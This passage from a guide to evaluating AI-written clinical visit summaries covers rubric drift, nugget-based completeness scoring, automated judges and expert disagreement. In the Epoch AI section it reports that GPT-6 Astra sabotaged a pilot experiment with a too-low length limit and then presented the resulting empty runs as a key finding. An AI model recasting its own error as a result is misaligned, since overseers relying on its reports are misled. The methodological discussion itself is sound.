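If people adjust their criteria to the outputs, they may approve whatever the system usually does. The proper-noun case looks like an example, because two participants relaxed a rule after seeing how often the system broke it. They may have been right, since the prompt didn't require proper nouns. But if graders relax a standard whenever a fault is common, they can't use it to measure that fault.

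Practice in grading doesn't necessarily protect against this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over two rounds and became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round, they were more satisfied with denser answers and found answers with several references more credible, though they didn't consistently check the quality of those references. A clinician who reads 60 fluent summaries could likewise come to expect fluency and overlook what is missing.

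The developers on Szymanski and colleagues' team had a habit that could make this worse. When most outputs got a perfect score on a criterion, they suspected it was unimportant and tried another. That makes sense for choosing between two models, but the clinic has a different purpose and should keep the criterion "does not reverse an instruction about a drug" even if 999 of the 1,000 summaries pass.

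Shankar and colleagues suggest that criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare graders to courts, which refine the law case by case, and quote a legal scholar who wants judges to admit that a ruling is "the best I can do now". They doubt that more time would have ended the drift, but their 40-minute sessions were too short to test this. Even if they are right, their argument only explains why criteria change. The clinic also needs a way to tell whether a change improves the criteria or just lowers the standard to fit the outputs, and four safeguards can help.

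Each change to the criteria should have a written reason that is about the people who use the summaries. "A visit with four problems can't be summarised in 100 words" is a good reason to drop a word limit, and "most of the summaries are longer than that" is a bad one. Under *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for automated judges, teams should record each criterion with its definition and explain how they validated any new ones. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' research kept records of why her team had chosen its measures, so that her colleagues would not have to start again. None of this research measured whether written reasons keep standards from slipping.

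One person, the requirement owner, should approve every change, and it should not be someone who built or bought the system. In one of the companies that van der Maden and colleagues studied, the team measured whether documents supported the answers because its members objected to that measure least. An owner can instead ask what the reader needs. This safeguard also rests on practice and common sense.

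Reading fresh outputs from another system may help a reader notice what the first system never does. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 259 spreadsheet tasks. Its program generates a rubric for each task, grades attempts with it, and revises the rubric if the attempts expose a fault. The program revised 30 rubrics when it had attempts from one model and 29 when it had attempts from three, but it had found no fault in 20 of those 29 when it had only one model's attempt.

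AI agents audited 19 of these 20 revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some harmful revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. On these tasks, the revised rubrics also passed 61% of the wrong outputs from one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for the original rubrics. Part of this rise is legitimate, because "wrong" meant different from the benchmark's stored answer, which the audit found faulty on 11 of the 19 tasks. The rest is the leniency that the objection predicts. So a second system helps expose gaps in a rubric, but it can't expose a fault that every system shares. Spreadsheets also differ greatly from visit summaries, and language models did all the writing and grading in this experiment.

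**Regrading earlier outputs.** After changing a criterion, the clinician should use the new wording to regrade the outputs she has already read. Several of Shankar and colleagues' participants went back to correct earlier grades. One of the experts in Chopra and colleagues' study said that without a rubric based on the essays themselves, "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple". Because the texts stay the same, regrading also shows the effect of the change. If a new wording turns 11 failures into passes, the owner should know before approving it.

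### A procedure for the first rubric version

The following procedure combines these findings with ordinary practice. Its numbers are rules of thumb, but simple arithmetic shows what they can and can't achieve.

1. **Read about 30 outputs, drawn at random.** No study here tested how many are enough. EvalGen's minimum was five, and one participant thought everyone should read at least 20. If a fault affects a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ random ones is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 30 outputs, this is 96% for a fault in one output in ten, 79% for one in twenty, and only 26% for one in a hundred. Rare but dangerous faults therefore need a deliberate search, for instance among visits with several drug changes. Add about ten outputs from another system.

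2. **Take open notes.** Write down what is wrong or missing in each output in plain words, without scores or a list of criteria. Qualitative researchers call this open coding, and Shankar and colleagues used it to analyse their own interviews. It is an established method for finding themes in text, but nobody in these studies tested whether it produces better rubrics. Suggestions from a language model can come afterwards.

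3. **Group the notes by failure.** Two notes belong together if the same correction would fix both. This step rests on practice.

4. **Write one yes-or-no criterion for each failure.** Say when it applies, and give an example that passes and one that fails. Three of Shankar and colleagues' participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall grade, which supports grading each criterion separately. The choice of yes or no over a finer scale follows common industry practice, and none of these studies compared the two. Mark the criteria that every output must meet, since, as one participant put it, there are others "where you can be okay with failing".

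5. **Try the draft on new outputs, ten at a time.** Stop when two batches in a row lead to no new or altered criterion. Van der Maden and colleagues ended their interviews on a similar principle, when further interviews added little. If 20 random outputs reveal nothing new, the share of outputs that would require a change is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. The real confidence is somewhat lower, because the team stops at the first quiet run it meets. To bring the figure below 5%, the clinic would need about 60 such outputs in a row.

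6. **Look for faulty criteria.** Hasanbeig and colleagues list four kinds of fault: a criterion demands something the task doesn't require, an important difference between outputs has no criterion, a grader can't decide from the available evidence, or every output gets the same result. They treat the last as a warning only, because all outputs may rightly meet a safety requirement.

7. **Freeze the rubric version.** Give it a number and a date, and store the wording, the examples, the reasons for changes and the owner's approval. Every label and score from then on carries the version number. New ideas go on a list for the next version, because changing the wording halfway through would leave the clinic with labels made under two standards. Comparing scores from different versions takes further work.

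The clinician would read at least 50 of the clinic's summaries this way, on top of the 100 she will label later. If that is too much, a nurse could take the first notes and bring her the doubtful cases. The clinic should keep these first summaries out of the calibration sample, because she will have fitted the criteria to them.

### One round at the clinic

The clinician reads 30 summaries together with their transcripts. She then groups her notes and drafts four criteria. (All the details of this round are invented.)

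| Her note | Summaries | Draft criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "New drug, but no dose" | 5 | If the doctor changed a medication, the summary gives its name, dose and frequency. |
| "Says no fever, but nobody asked" | 3 | The conversation mentions every symptom that the summary says the patient doesn't have. |
| "Where is the warning about coughing blood?" | 5 | If the doctor said which symptoms need urgent care, the summary lists them. |
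| "Too long" | 4 | The summary has at most 100 words. |

She then reads another model's summaries of ten of the same visits. The doctor warned about urgent symptoms in six of these visits, and the other model recorded the warning in five. This surprises her, because she had come to expect summaries to leave such warnings out. She goes back to the first 30 summaries and finds that the doctor gave a warning in 14 of those visits and that 11 of the 14 summaries omit it. She had noted the omission five times, all in the first dozen summaries, and had then stopped noticing it. The senior doctor responsible for the requirements keeps the criterion, and regrading adds six failures to the original five.

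Three of the four summaries she had marked as too long cover visits with at least three separate problems. She proposes replacing the word limit with "states each fact only once", explaining that complicated visits need more words. The owner agrees. On regrading, three of the four pass, and the fourth still fails because it gives the same blood pressure reading twice.

She also suggests requiring the reason for every medication change. The owner decides against it for now because the clinic's prescribing record already contains the reason, and files the suggestion with that explanation.

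In the next batch of ten, one summary lists the patient as having lung disease, when her mother had it. The clinician adds a fifth criterion, "attributes every condition to the right person", checks the earlier summaries against it, and finds no other case. The next two batches lead to no changes. After 60 summaries from its own system, the clinic freezes version 1 with five criteria and makes two of them mandatory, the one on medication and the one on attributing conditions to the right person.

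That leaves her notes on seven summaries, where she had written only that something was missing. It was different each time: an allergy, a test result, the patient's fear of cancer. She can't turn these notes into a single yes-or-no question that two people would answer the same way, so version 1 has no criterion for completeness.

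## Turning completeness into something that can be checked

Before writing a criterion for completeness, the clinician has to know who will read the summary, what they will use it for, and which source it should cover. Summary A of the cough visit may be complete enough for the doctor who saw the patient, but not for a colleague who takes over. If the patient's file lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned during the visit, a summary of the conversation can leave it out, but a summary meant to replace the file has to include it.

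In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) consider it practically impossible to settle on a definite list of facts that an answer should contain. They instead take a fixed set of texts and measure completeness as the share of its facts relevant to the user's question that the answer includes. The clinic's fixed text is the transcript, and its question could be "what does the treating doctor need to know at the next appointment?" Agreeing on a question might also have reduced the disagreement over omissions among the general practitioners in Moramarco and colleagues' study.

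### Nuggets and recall

The idea of listing *nuggets*, small pieces of information that a grader looks for one at a time, comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a contest with three types of question, scored separately, one of which asked for definitions. Because a definition question has many good answers, a NIST assessor first listed facts that she could judge as present or absent. She marked the facts that a good answer had to contain as *vital* and the others, which were welcome but not necessary, as *okay*. She then read each system's answer and ticked off the nuggets it contained, whatever its wording. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees found that people agreed well enough on the basic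 concepts to make *recall*, the share of nuggets that an answer contains, a usable measure.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both of the assessor's steps with a program called AutoNuggetizer. They tested it at TREC 2024, where systems had to answer real web-search questions in at most 400 words, using documents from a large collection. AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and works as follows:

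1. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in batches and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
3. It reads an answer and decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.
4. The program computes recall.

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, set out several ways to do the last step. Each nugget $i$ gets a credit $s_i$ of 1 if the answer contains it fully, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not. If $v$ is the set of vital nuggets and $o$ the set of okay nuggets, then

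$$\text{vital recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in v} s_i}{|v|} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in v} s_i + 0.5\sum_{i \in o} s_i}{|v| + 0.5\,|o|}$$

The strict versions give no credit for a partial match. TREC's main score was strict vital recall.

### The cough visit as a list

Suppose the clinician lists ten nuggets for the cough visit, six vital and four okay, and checks summary A against them. Months later, the clinic decides its summaries must also serve a colleague who takes over the patient, so anything the doctor asked about and the patient denied is now vital.

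| Nugget | In summary A? | Importance before | Importance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for six weeks | fully | vital | vital |
| Lisinopril is the probable cause | fully | vital | vital |
| Stop lisinopril | fully | vital | vital |
| Start losartan 50 mg once daily | fully | vital | vital |
| Return if still coughing after four weeks | fully | vital | vital |
| Test kidney function and potassium in two weeks | partly | vital | vital |
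| The lisinopril dose was 10 mg | fully | okay | okay |
| The patient doesn't smoke | no | okay | **vital** |
| She hasn't coughed up blood | no | okay | **vital** |
| She fears lung disease | no | okay | okay |

Summary A mentions only "a blood test", so it gets partial credit for the sixth nugget. It fully contains five of the six vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its strict vital recall is 5/6, or 0.83. After the change there are eight vital nuggets, and the same summary's strict vital recall is 5/8, or 0.63. If the partial match counts as half, vital recall falls from 0.92 to 0.69 and weighted recall from 0.75 to 0.67. Summary B contains all ten nuggets and scores 1 before and after the change.

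Nobody had to read either summary again, because whether summary A mentions smoking is a fact about the text, whereas the importance of smoking is a decision by the clinic. The clinic should therefore store them separately. One table records, for each output and nugget, whether the match is full, partial or absent. Another records the importance of each nugget under each rubric version. If a grader had instead written down "completeness: 4 out of 5", the clinic would have no way to work out what the summary deserves under the new requirement. (Comparing two systems under two rubric versions raises further problems.)

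This only works for nuggets that were on the list before the change. If the clinician had left smoking off because it was only okay, someone would have to go back to the transcript and the summaries. She should therefore list okay nuggets generously, rather than keep only the twenty most important nuggets as AutoNuggetizer does.

Importance should also be set by nugget type, because each visit has its own list. With 1,000 lists, raising the importance of "the patient doesn't smoke" one visit at a time would be impractical. If every such nugget has the type "asked about and denied", changing one entry in the importance table changes the importance of all of them.

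The size of the nuggets also affects the score. The clinician could split the blood-test nugget into kidney function, potassium and the two-week date. This would remove the partial match, but an omitted blood test would then count as three missed nuggets instead of one. The NIST assessors made similar choices when they edited GPT-4o's drafts. For a question about African rulers and the slave trade, they split one vital nugget, about the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, into three okay ones. A rule such as "one instruction, one nugget" at least keeps the choice consistent between visits.

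### How far automatic nuggets agree with people

The NIST assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about one hour to edit a draft. A visit has only one transcript, so the clinician would be much faster. But even at ten minutes a visit, 1,000 lists would take 167 hours, so the clinic will want to automate some of the work. TREC could also use each list to grade 45 sets of answers, but the clinic has only one summary per visit to grade until it tries a new system on the same transcripts.

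Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings of the 45 sets of answers using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The fully automatic ranking had a τ of 0.887 with a ranking for which assessors had edited GPT-4o's nuggets and done the matching themselves, which means about 94% of pairs were in the same order. Against a ranking based on nuggets that assessors had written from scratch, τ was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the drop comes from using only 20 questions in that comparison instead of 36, since a 20-question subset of the edited nuggets gave 0.826. Pradeep and colleagues suggest the rest may come from anchoring, meaning that the assessors who edited drafts may have stayed close to them.

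Agreement on individual questions was much lower, with an average τ between 0.36 and 0.54. For example, one answer to the slave-trade question contained four of nine vital nuggets according to GPT-4o's nuggets and matching, but one of six according to the assessor's. Both lists included the nugget that rulers took captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentioned transport to the coast but no forts, which GPT-4o counted as a full match and the assessor counted as no match.

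When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching, the average τ on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors overall. On the same edited nuggets, it found full matches in 27% of cases and partial matches in 19%, while the assessors found 36% and 7%. Their average scores differ by more than eight percentage points under strict matching, but by only about two when partial matches get half credit. Because the gap depends on the formula, this is another reason to store the three-way label and choose the formula later.

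*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that write the related-work section of a scientific paper. Its nugget score used nuggets drawn from the human-written section, so a generated section could differ in wording and order without losing marks on that score. The annotators, computer-science doctoral students, agreed with the language model on 72% of decisions about whether a nugget was vital and 70% of decisions about whether a text contained it. These figures do not correct for chance agreement. If both the annotators and the model called 60% of nuggets vital, for example, 72% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.42.

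Patel and colleagues scored five systems with three models as judges, and the choice of judge affected nugget scores more than any other measure. The nugget scores from GPT-4o and Llama 4 had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.82 or more on every other measure. Five systems are too few for a precise estimate, but a clinic that changed its matching model could easily mistake the resulting shift in scores for a change in completeness.

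*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helped separate errors in writing nuggets from errors in matching them. Its nuggets are questions with one or more accepted answers, so "305 feet" and "93 meters" both count for the height of the Statue of Liberty. The paper ranked systems from two other TREC tasks, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, and compared the results with rankings produced entirely by people.

| Who wrote the nuggets (matching automatic) | τ, NeuCLIR 2024 | τ, RAGTIME 2025 |
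|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| People | 0.630 | 0.578 |

Human-written nuggets helped only a little, so automatic matching probably accounts for most of the remaining disagreement. Matching also depends on the software version. An earlier experiment with the same human-written nuggets gave 0.73, while Li and colleagues found 0.63. They attribute the difference to randomness in the model's output and a stricter version of the matching program. The models they name are from 2024, so current ones may well match better, but the clinic would have to check this on its own summaries.

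Li and colleagues also found a risk in using related models for writing and grading. Ten of the RAGTIME systems used a Llama model to draft their own nuggets while writing their reports, and they got inflated scores when the grading nuggets also came from Llama. Agreement with the ranking from human-written nuggets was only 0.319 for Llama's nuggets, compared with 0.734 for those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The clinic should draft its nuggets with a different model from the one that writes its summaries.

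In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes leaving the drafting to people. In her prototype, an expert highlights important passages and takes notes before any model makes a suggestion. The model then turns the notes into a clearly worded nugget and shows which outputs the nugget would match, so the expert can correct wording that is too broad or too narrow. The expert goes first to avoid anchoring, because people who see a machine's proposal first tend to accept it. Dietz reports no agreement figures for the prototype, though the TREC results are consistent with her concern.

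In her design, experts find nuggets by reading the systems' outputs. That would not suit the clinic, because the outputs can't reveal a fact that every system leaves out. The clinician should list the facts from the transcript before she reads the summary. She could write the lists for the 100 visits she grades and leave the other 900 to a model. Comparing the model's lists with hers on those 100 visits would also show how far they differ.

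### Searching directly for omissions

The clinic could also skip the list and ask a model what a summary leaves out. Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding missing facts.

The entailment method splits the output and the source texts into single statements, and a model decides for each pair whether one implies the other. A summary with 20 statements and a transcript with 60 relevant ones would require 5,940 comparisons. The question-and-answer method generates questions from all the texts, answers them using the output and each source separately, and compares the answers. In the direct method, a model gets the question, the sources and the output in one prompt and lists the facts that the output covers and those it omits.

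Dejl and colleagues checked the best version of each method by hand on 50 examples built from contradictory Wikipedia passages. The direct method gave fully correct results for 88%, the question-and-answer method for 66% and the entailment method for 48%.

The simplest method performed best, but its results depended more on the model. In automatic tests with five models, its average performance varied almost five times as much as that of the question-and-answer method. It also did worse with three of the five models on a second dataset with longer texts, where it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words. The clinic could have the same problem, because consultation transcripts are long and informal.

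The direct method also draws up a new list every time, so its score can change even when the summary hasn't. Scores from different methods aren't comparable. Dejl and colleagues used the two better methods to grade one model's answers to questions from Reddit. The average was 0.83 with the direct method and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method, probably because the question-and-answer method split the texts into more facts. The clinic would do better to base the score on its stored nuggets and use the direct method to find facts that belong on the list.

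### What recall misses

A summary can have perfect recall and still omit something important if nobody put it on the list. One safeguard is direct search, and another is to have two people independently write lists for a few visits. If the clinician lists ten nuggets and a nurse lists eight, six of them the same, they have found 12 in total. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, for the true number. That is probably too low, because both people will notice the obvious facts, but an estimate far above the combined total would suggest that the lists are missing facts. When the clinic adds a nugget, someone has to look for it in the stored summaries of that visit, but the existing matches remain valid.

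A dangerous error also lowers recall much as an omission does. The altered copy of summary B that says "continue lisinopril" lacks one vital nugget, "stop lisinopril", so its strict vital recall is 5/6. Summary A has the same score, although its only fault is a vague reference to a blood test.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, found this problem on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then make two altered copies of every answer, one without its most important fact and one with that fact falsified. For questions with a single correct answer, such as the tribe to which Geronimo belonged, the average scores were:

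| | Original | Fact missing | Fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Vital recall fell much further than overall recall, which is a good argument for marking items by importance. But on both measures the false answers scored higher than the incomplete ones. Some of the false answers contained the correct fact further on, and recall counts that fact without deducting for the contradiction.

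Dietz's remedy is a third category, *avoid*, for information that an output should not contain. The clinic could add "continue lisinopril" as an avoid nugget, but it can't foresee every error, so it still needs separate criteria for accuracy. A summary that reverses an instruction about a drug should fail regardless of its recall.

Having very few or very many vital nuggets causes problems. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) found that 13 of 50 questions at TREC 2003 had only one or two. With one vital nugget, strict recall can only be 0 or 1, so a single doubtful match determines the score. With many, nearly every output fails a rule that requires all of them. Wanner and colleagues applied such a rule to open-ended requests, such as a biography. It failed 87% of the original answers and 91% of those with the main fact removed, so it hardly distinguished them. The clinic can reserve the all-or-nothing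 rule for a few types of nugget, such as medication changes, and average the recall of the others over many visits.

Then there is length. A summary that copies the whole transcript contains every nugget. Pradeep and colleagues found in their 2024 results that longer answers tended to have higher vital recall, even with the 400-word limit, though answers of the same length also differed widely. Recall therefore needs a counterweight. One is *precision*:

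$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the output that match a vital or okay nugget}}{\text{all statements in the output}}$$

If the transcript of the cough visit contains 200 statements, ten of which match nuggets, a full copy has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. But to calculate precision, somebody has to divide every output into statements, and Voorhees found in 2003 that precision was harder to measure than recall. She used the length of the answer as a crude substitute, which matched people's opinions of the definitions well enough.

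The clinic dropped its 100-word limit because complicated visits need more words. It could allow eight words for every vital or okay nugget. The cough visit would then get 80 words, so summary A (30 words) and summary B (65 words) would both fit. A visit with four problems and 25 nuggets would get 200. Eight is a guess, which the clinic can adjust after seeing which summaries its doctors find too long. The clinic should report recall and length side by side, because a combined score wouldn't show which had changed.

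### When readers disagree about importance

Lin and Demner-Fushman argued that dividing nuggets into vital and okay makes scores unstable. Disagreement between assessors over whether a single nugget is vital or okay can change a score considerably, especially when there are few vital nuggets. One solution, called the "nugget pyramid", is to ask several people and weight each nugget by the number who call it vital. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) compared ways of combining assessors' opinions and found that the nugget pyramid's results correlated closely with those of methods designed to represent a real user.

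Suppose one of three doctors considers the patient's fear of lung disease vital. In the pyramid it counts for a third as much as a nugget on which all three agree. That is sensible if the doctors have the same use for the summary but judge differently. But if that doctor wants it because she is taking over the patient, a weight of one third suits none of them. The clinic should then keep a separate importance column for each kind of reader and publish two recall figures. This adds almost no work, because both figures use the same matches. Deciding whether experts disagree for a legitimate reason or because one of them is mistaken is a separate task.

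### Clarity, tone and other qualities

The clinic can make some parts of clarity and tone checkable in the same way. For a summary that patients will read, "clear" could become "explains every abbreviation" and "says when to take each drug". "Respectful" could become "does not blame the patient for missed appointments", which works like an avoid nugget. As with completeness, the clinic can store what a grader found in each summary and decide later how much each finding matters.

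This works for faults that a reader can point to in the text, but not for qualities that depend on how the parts fit together. If someone shuffled the sentences of summary B, its nugget recall would still be 1, but a doctor would struggle to follow it. Pradeep and colleagues left fluency out of their score for TREC. Patel and colleagues showed a model two whole texts and asked which was better organised. The model agreed with people in 78% of cases, and the three judges' scores for the five systems had correlations of at least 0.97.

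Checking tone has the same limit. A summary can avoid every phrase on the clinic's list and still sound cold to a patient who has just learned that she needs a chest X-ray. The clinic can use a short list to catch specific faults, then have people read pairs of whole summaries and say which one they would rather receive.

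## Collecting expert judgements when experts disagree

The clinic now has a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria, a method for listing nuggets, and a clinician with time to grade about 100 summaries. The clinic will use her labels to decide whether to trust its automated judge. If another doctor would label many of the same summaries differently, the clinic needs to find out why before treating her labels as the standard.

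### Who grades and what they see

An expert here is someone who can tell whether an output would serve its reader. A doctor can tell whether a colleague could continue treatment from a summary, but a patient is the better judge of whether she understands the summary written for her. Expertise also depends on the criterion. A nurse can check that a summary lists every medication change, but a doctor has to decide whether "probable asthma" is a fair inference from the conversation.

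Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, cost less than experts, but Reiter warns that they may have a language model do the grading, so the clinic could end up testing one model against another. The clinic also shouldn't let its developers take over the grading, as developers did on Szymanski and colleagues' chatbot team, because the people who build a judge shouldn't supply the labels that test it. Szymanski and colleagues' experts also worried about their knowledge going into training data, so the clinic should tell its graders beforehand how it will use their labels.

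A second doctor should independently grade about 30 of the 100 summaries, because one person's labels can't show whether experts disagree. Both doctors need the transcript, the summary, the frozen version of the rubric and a note of who will read the summary. They shouldn't see each other's labels or the judge's scores.

Showing experts a model's suggestions would save time. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, cite an experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per translated passage with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. Skipping the passages that looked free of errors also cut the cost by 24%. But labels collected this way can't fairly test a judge, because the experts could be swayed by the model's suggestions and nobody would check the outputs it wrongly passed.

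Graders also shouldn't know which system wrote a summary. A clinic that compares an old system with a new one should mix their summaries in random order, because a doctor who expects the new system to be better may grade its summaries more generously. Doctors may still recognise a system by its style, so the clinic can ask them afterwards to guess which system wrote each summary. Including a few summaries written by doctors would also show whether the graders hold the machine to a standard that people don't meet.

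### Forms of judgement

The altered copy of summary B tells the patient to continue the drug she should stop. An expert could record an opinion of this copy in several ways, some of which would remain more useful than others if the requirements changed.

| Form | Record for the altered copy | If the clinic adds a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 2 out of 5 | Regrade every summary |
| Yes or no per criterion | Fails "lists every medication change" | Grade only the new criterion |
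| Choice between two outputs | Worse than summary A | Repeat every comparison that the new criterion could reverse |
| Marked errors | "continue": major error | Keep the marks and look for the new kind of error |

An overall rating is quick and covers the whole text, including its organisation and tone. But two doctors can both give a 3 for unrelated reasons, and Reiter finds that rating scales seem to work less well for inaccuracies and omissions in today's fluent texts. A single overall question is still useful for checking the rubric. If a summary passes every criterion but the clinician wouldn't put it in the file, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

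Asking experts to choose the better of two outputs works well for qualities that are hard to define, such as organisation and tone. A strict doctor and a lenient one may agree that summary A is better than summary B even if they would never give the same marks. But the clinic can't tell from their choice whether either summary is acceptable, so it can't calculate a pass rate from it.

Marking errors gives the most detail to the people repairing the system. If a team changes how many points it deducts for a major or minor error, it can recalculate every score without rereading any text. An omission leaves no words in the output to mark, so annotators need to be able to mark the missing passage in the source.

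People often disagree about exactly where an error is. Researchers measure this with *character-level F1*, the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of one person's marked text the other also marked, and the reverse. If one doctor marks "continue" (8 characters) and another marks "continue lisinopril" (19 characters), their F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 8}{8 + 19} \approx 0.59$$

although both found the same error.

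Almaghout and colleagues report that in WMT's 2025 campaign, the best automated raters reached a character-level F1 of 9 to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. In their own test on translations from 2023, the gap was much smaller, with 43% between two people and 39% between a person and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two tests used different texts and automated raters, so it is hard to predict the gap for a current model on visit summaries. Agreement between people was below 50% in both tests, so one expert's exact marks are a poor answer key.

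When Almaghout and colleagues counted any overlap as a match, people agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33). They hardly agreed on which passages were free of errors (0.10). The clinic could therefore ask its doctors to mark only errors that might affect a patient's care.

For the 100 summaries, a yes or no for each criterion is the best main format, because most labels will still be valid if the rubric changes. For every "no", the doctor should also highlight the words responsible, or the line of the transcript that the summary left out. This takes little extra time, and the highlights will help settle disagreements later.

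### Hand grading at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by hand. The rubric items were those on which it would evaluate an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model's score is the share of items it meets, and 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

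A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Hong and colleagues point out that an October score of 65% doesn't mean a task is two-thirds automated, since a model may have met the easier items and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the scored outputs if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An average over rubric items can make such a mistake look small even if it ruins the experiment, which is why the clinic made two of its criteria mandatory.

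Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample of professional work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it keeps the test difficult, but the average then excludes work that models can already do.

The Remote Labor Index is stricter. Its human evaluators compare an AI system's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest at the time. The projects and models differ from Epoch's, but an all-or-nothing rule will nearly always give a lower figure than the share of rubric items met. All-or-nothing results are also harder to update. If Epoch decides a rubric item no longer matters, it can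 drop the item and recalculate, but a verdict of "not as good" doesn't record which faults led to it.

### Why two experts give different labels

Suppose the clinician passes a summary on one criterion and the second doctor fails it. Before they discuss it, each should write down the reason for their label, and the clinic should store both original labels. Otherwise, if a junior doctor changes a label out of deference to a senior colleague, the change could look like a corrected mistake.

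One of the graders may have made a *slip*, a label she would change on a second look. Slips are scattered across criteria, and pointing to the relevant line of the transcript usually settles them. Grading the same output twice also exposes them, so the clinic can add ten repeats to the clinician's pile some days later. Tiredness and a changing standard can produce similar inconsistencies. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight reports for an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. Using a script he had written to check himself, he found that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. This evidence comes from one judge and eight reports, but shorter sessions and a different random order for each grader are easy precautions.

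If the disagreements cluster on one criterion, its wording is the likely cause. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to infer what the writer meant, from vague ones, which rest on a poorly defined concept. For example, the clinic's medication criterion requires a dose. When a summary says "two tablets", one doctor may accept that and the other may want milligrams. More careful labelling won't resolve this, so the requirement owner has to choose a reading and issue a new rubric version, and the clinician has to recheck her earlier labels on that criterion.

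Disagreements caused by *missing expertise* occur when a particular person judges a particular subject. The two doctors might agree on everything except summaries that involve blood thinners, because one of them doesn't know that a particular combination of drugs is dangerous. She will probably change her label once she learns this. The clinic should send such cases to someone who knows the subject and add a "can't judge" option to the form so that nobody has to guess. Almaghout and colleagues found that people agreed especially poorly on translations in languages with little available data, and a shortage of qualified annotators may be part of the reason.

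Two doctors may still disagree after reading the same line, accepting the same facts and agreeing on what the criterion says, because they have *different values or needs*. One wants the summary to include the patient's fear of lung disease because it affects how she would talk to the patient, and the other thinks it belongs elsewhere in the file. Further training would only teach one of them to give the expected answer. The owner should decide whose need the summary serves, or keep a separate result for each kind of reader.

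### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single grader can also consider two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Most evaluation forms use *forced choice*, which makes the grader pick one answer. With a *response set*, the grader instead ticks every answer she considers reasonable.

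In this invented example, ten doctors grade two summaries on whether each one lists the symptoms that need urgent care. Under forced choice, doctors must answer "pass" or "fail", and any doctor who considers both answers reasonable picks "pass".

| | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who accept only "pass" | 6 | 0 |
| Doctors who accept both | 0 | 6 |
| Doctors who accept only "fail" | 4 | 4 |
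| **Forced choice: pass / fail** | **6 / 4** | **6 / 4** |
| **Response sets: accept pass / accept fail** | **6 / 4** | **6 / 10** |

Forced choice gives the same result for summaries C and D, even though the doctors are divided over C and all ten would accept a "fail" for D.

One automated judge, Judge 1, passes both summaries, while another, Judge 2, passes C and fails D. Judge 1 matches the majority on both summaries and Judge 2 only on C, so the usual test selects Judge 1. Yet on average, 60% of the doctors would accept Judge 1's verdicts and 80% would accept Judge 2's. Judge 2 scores lower under forced choice only because it resolves doubtful cases differently from the doctors.

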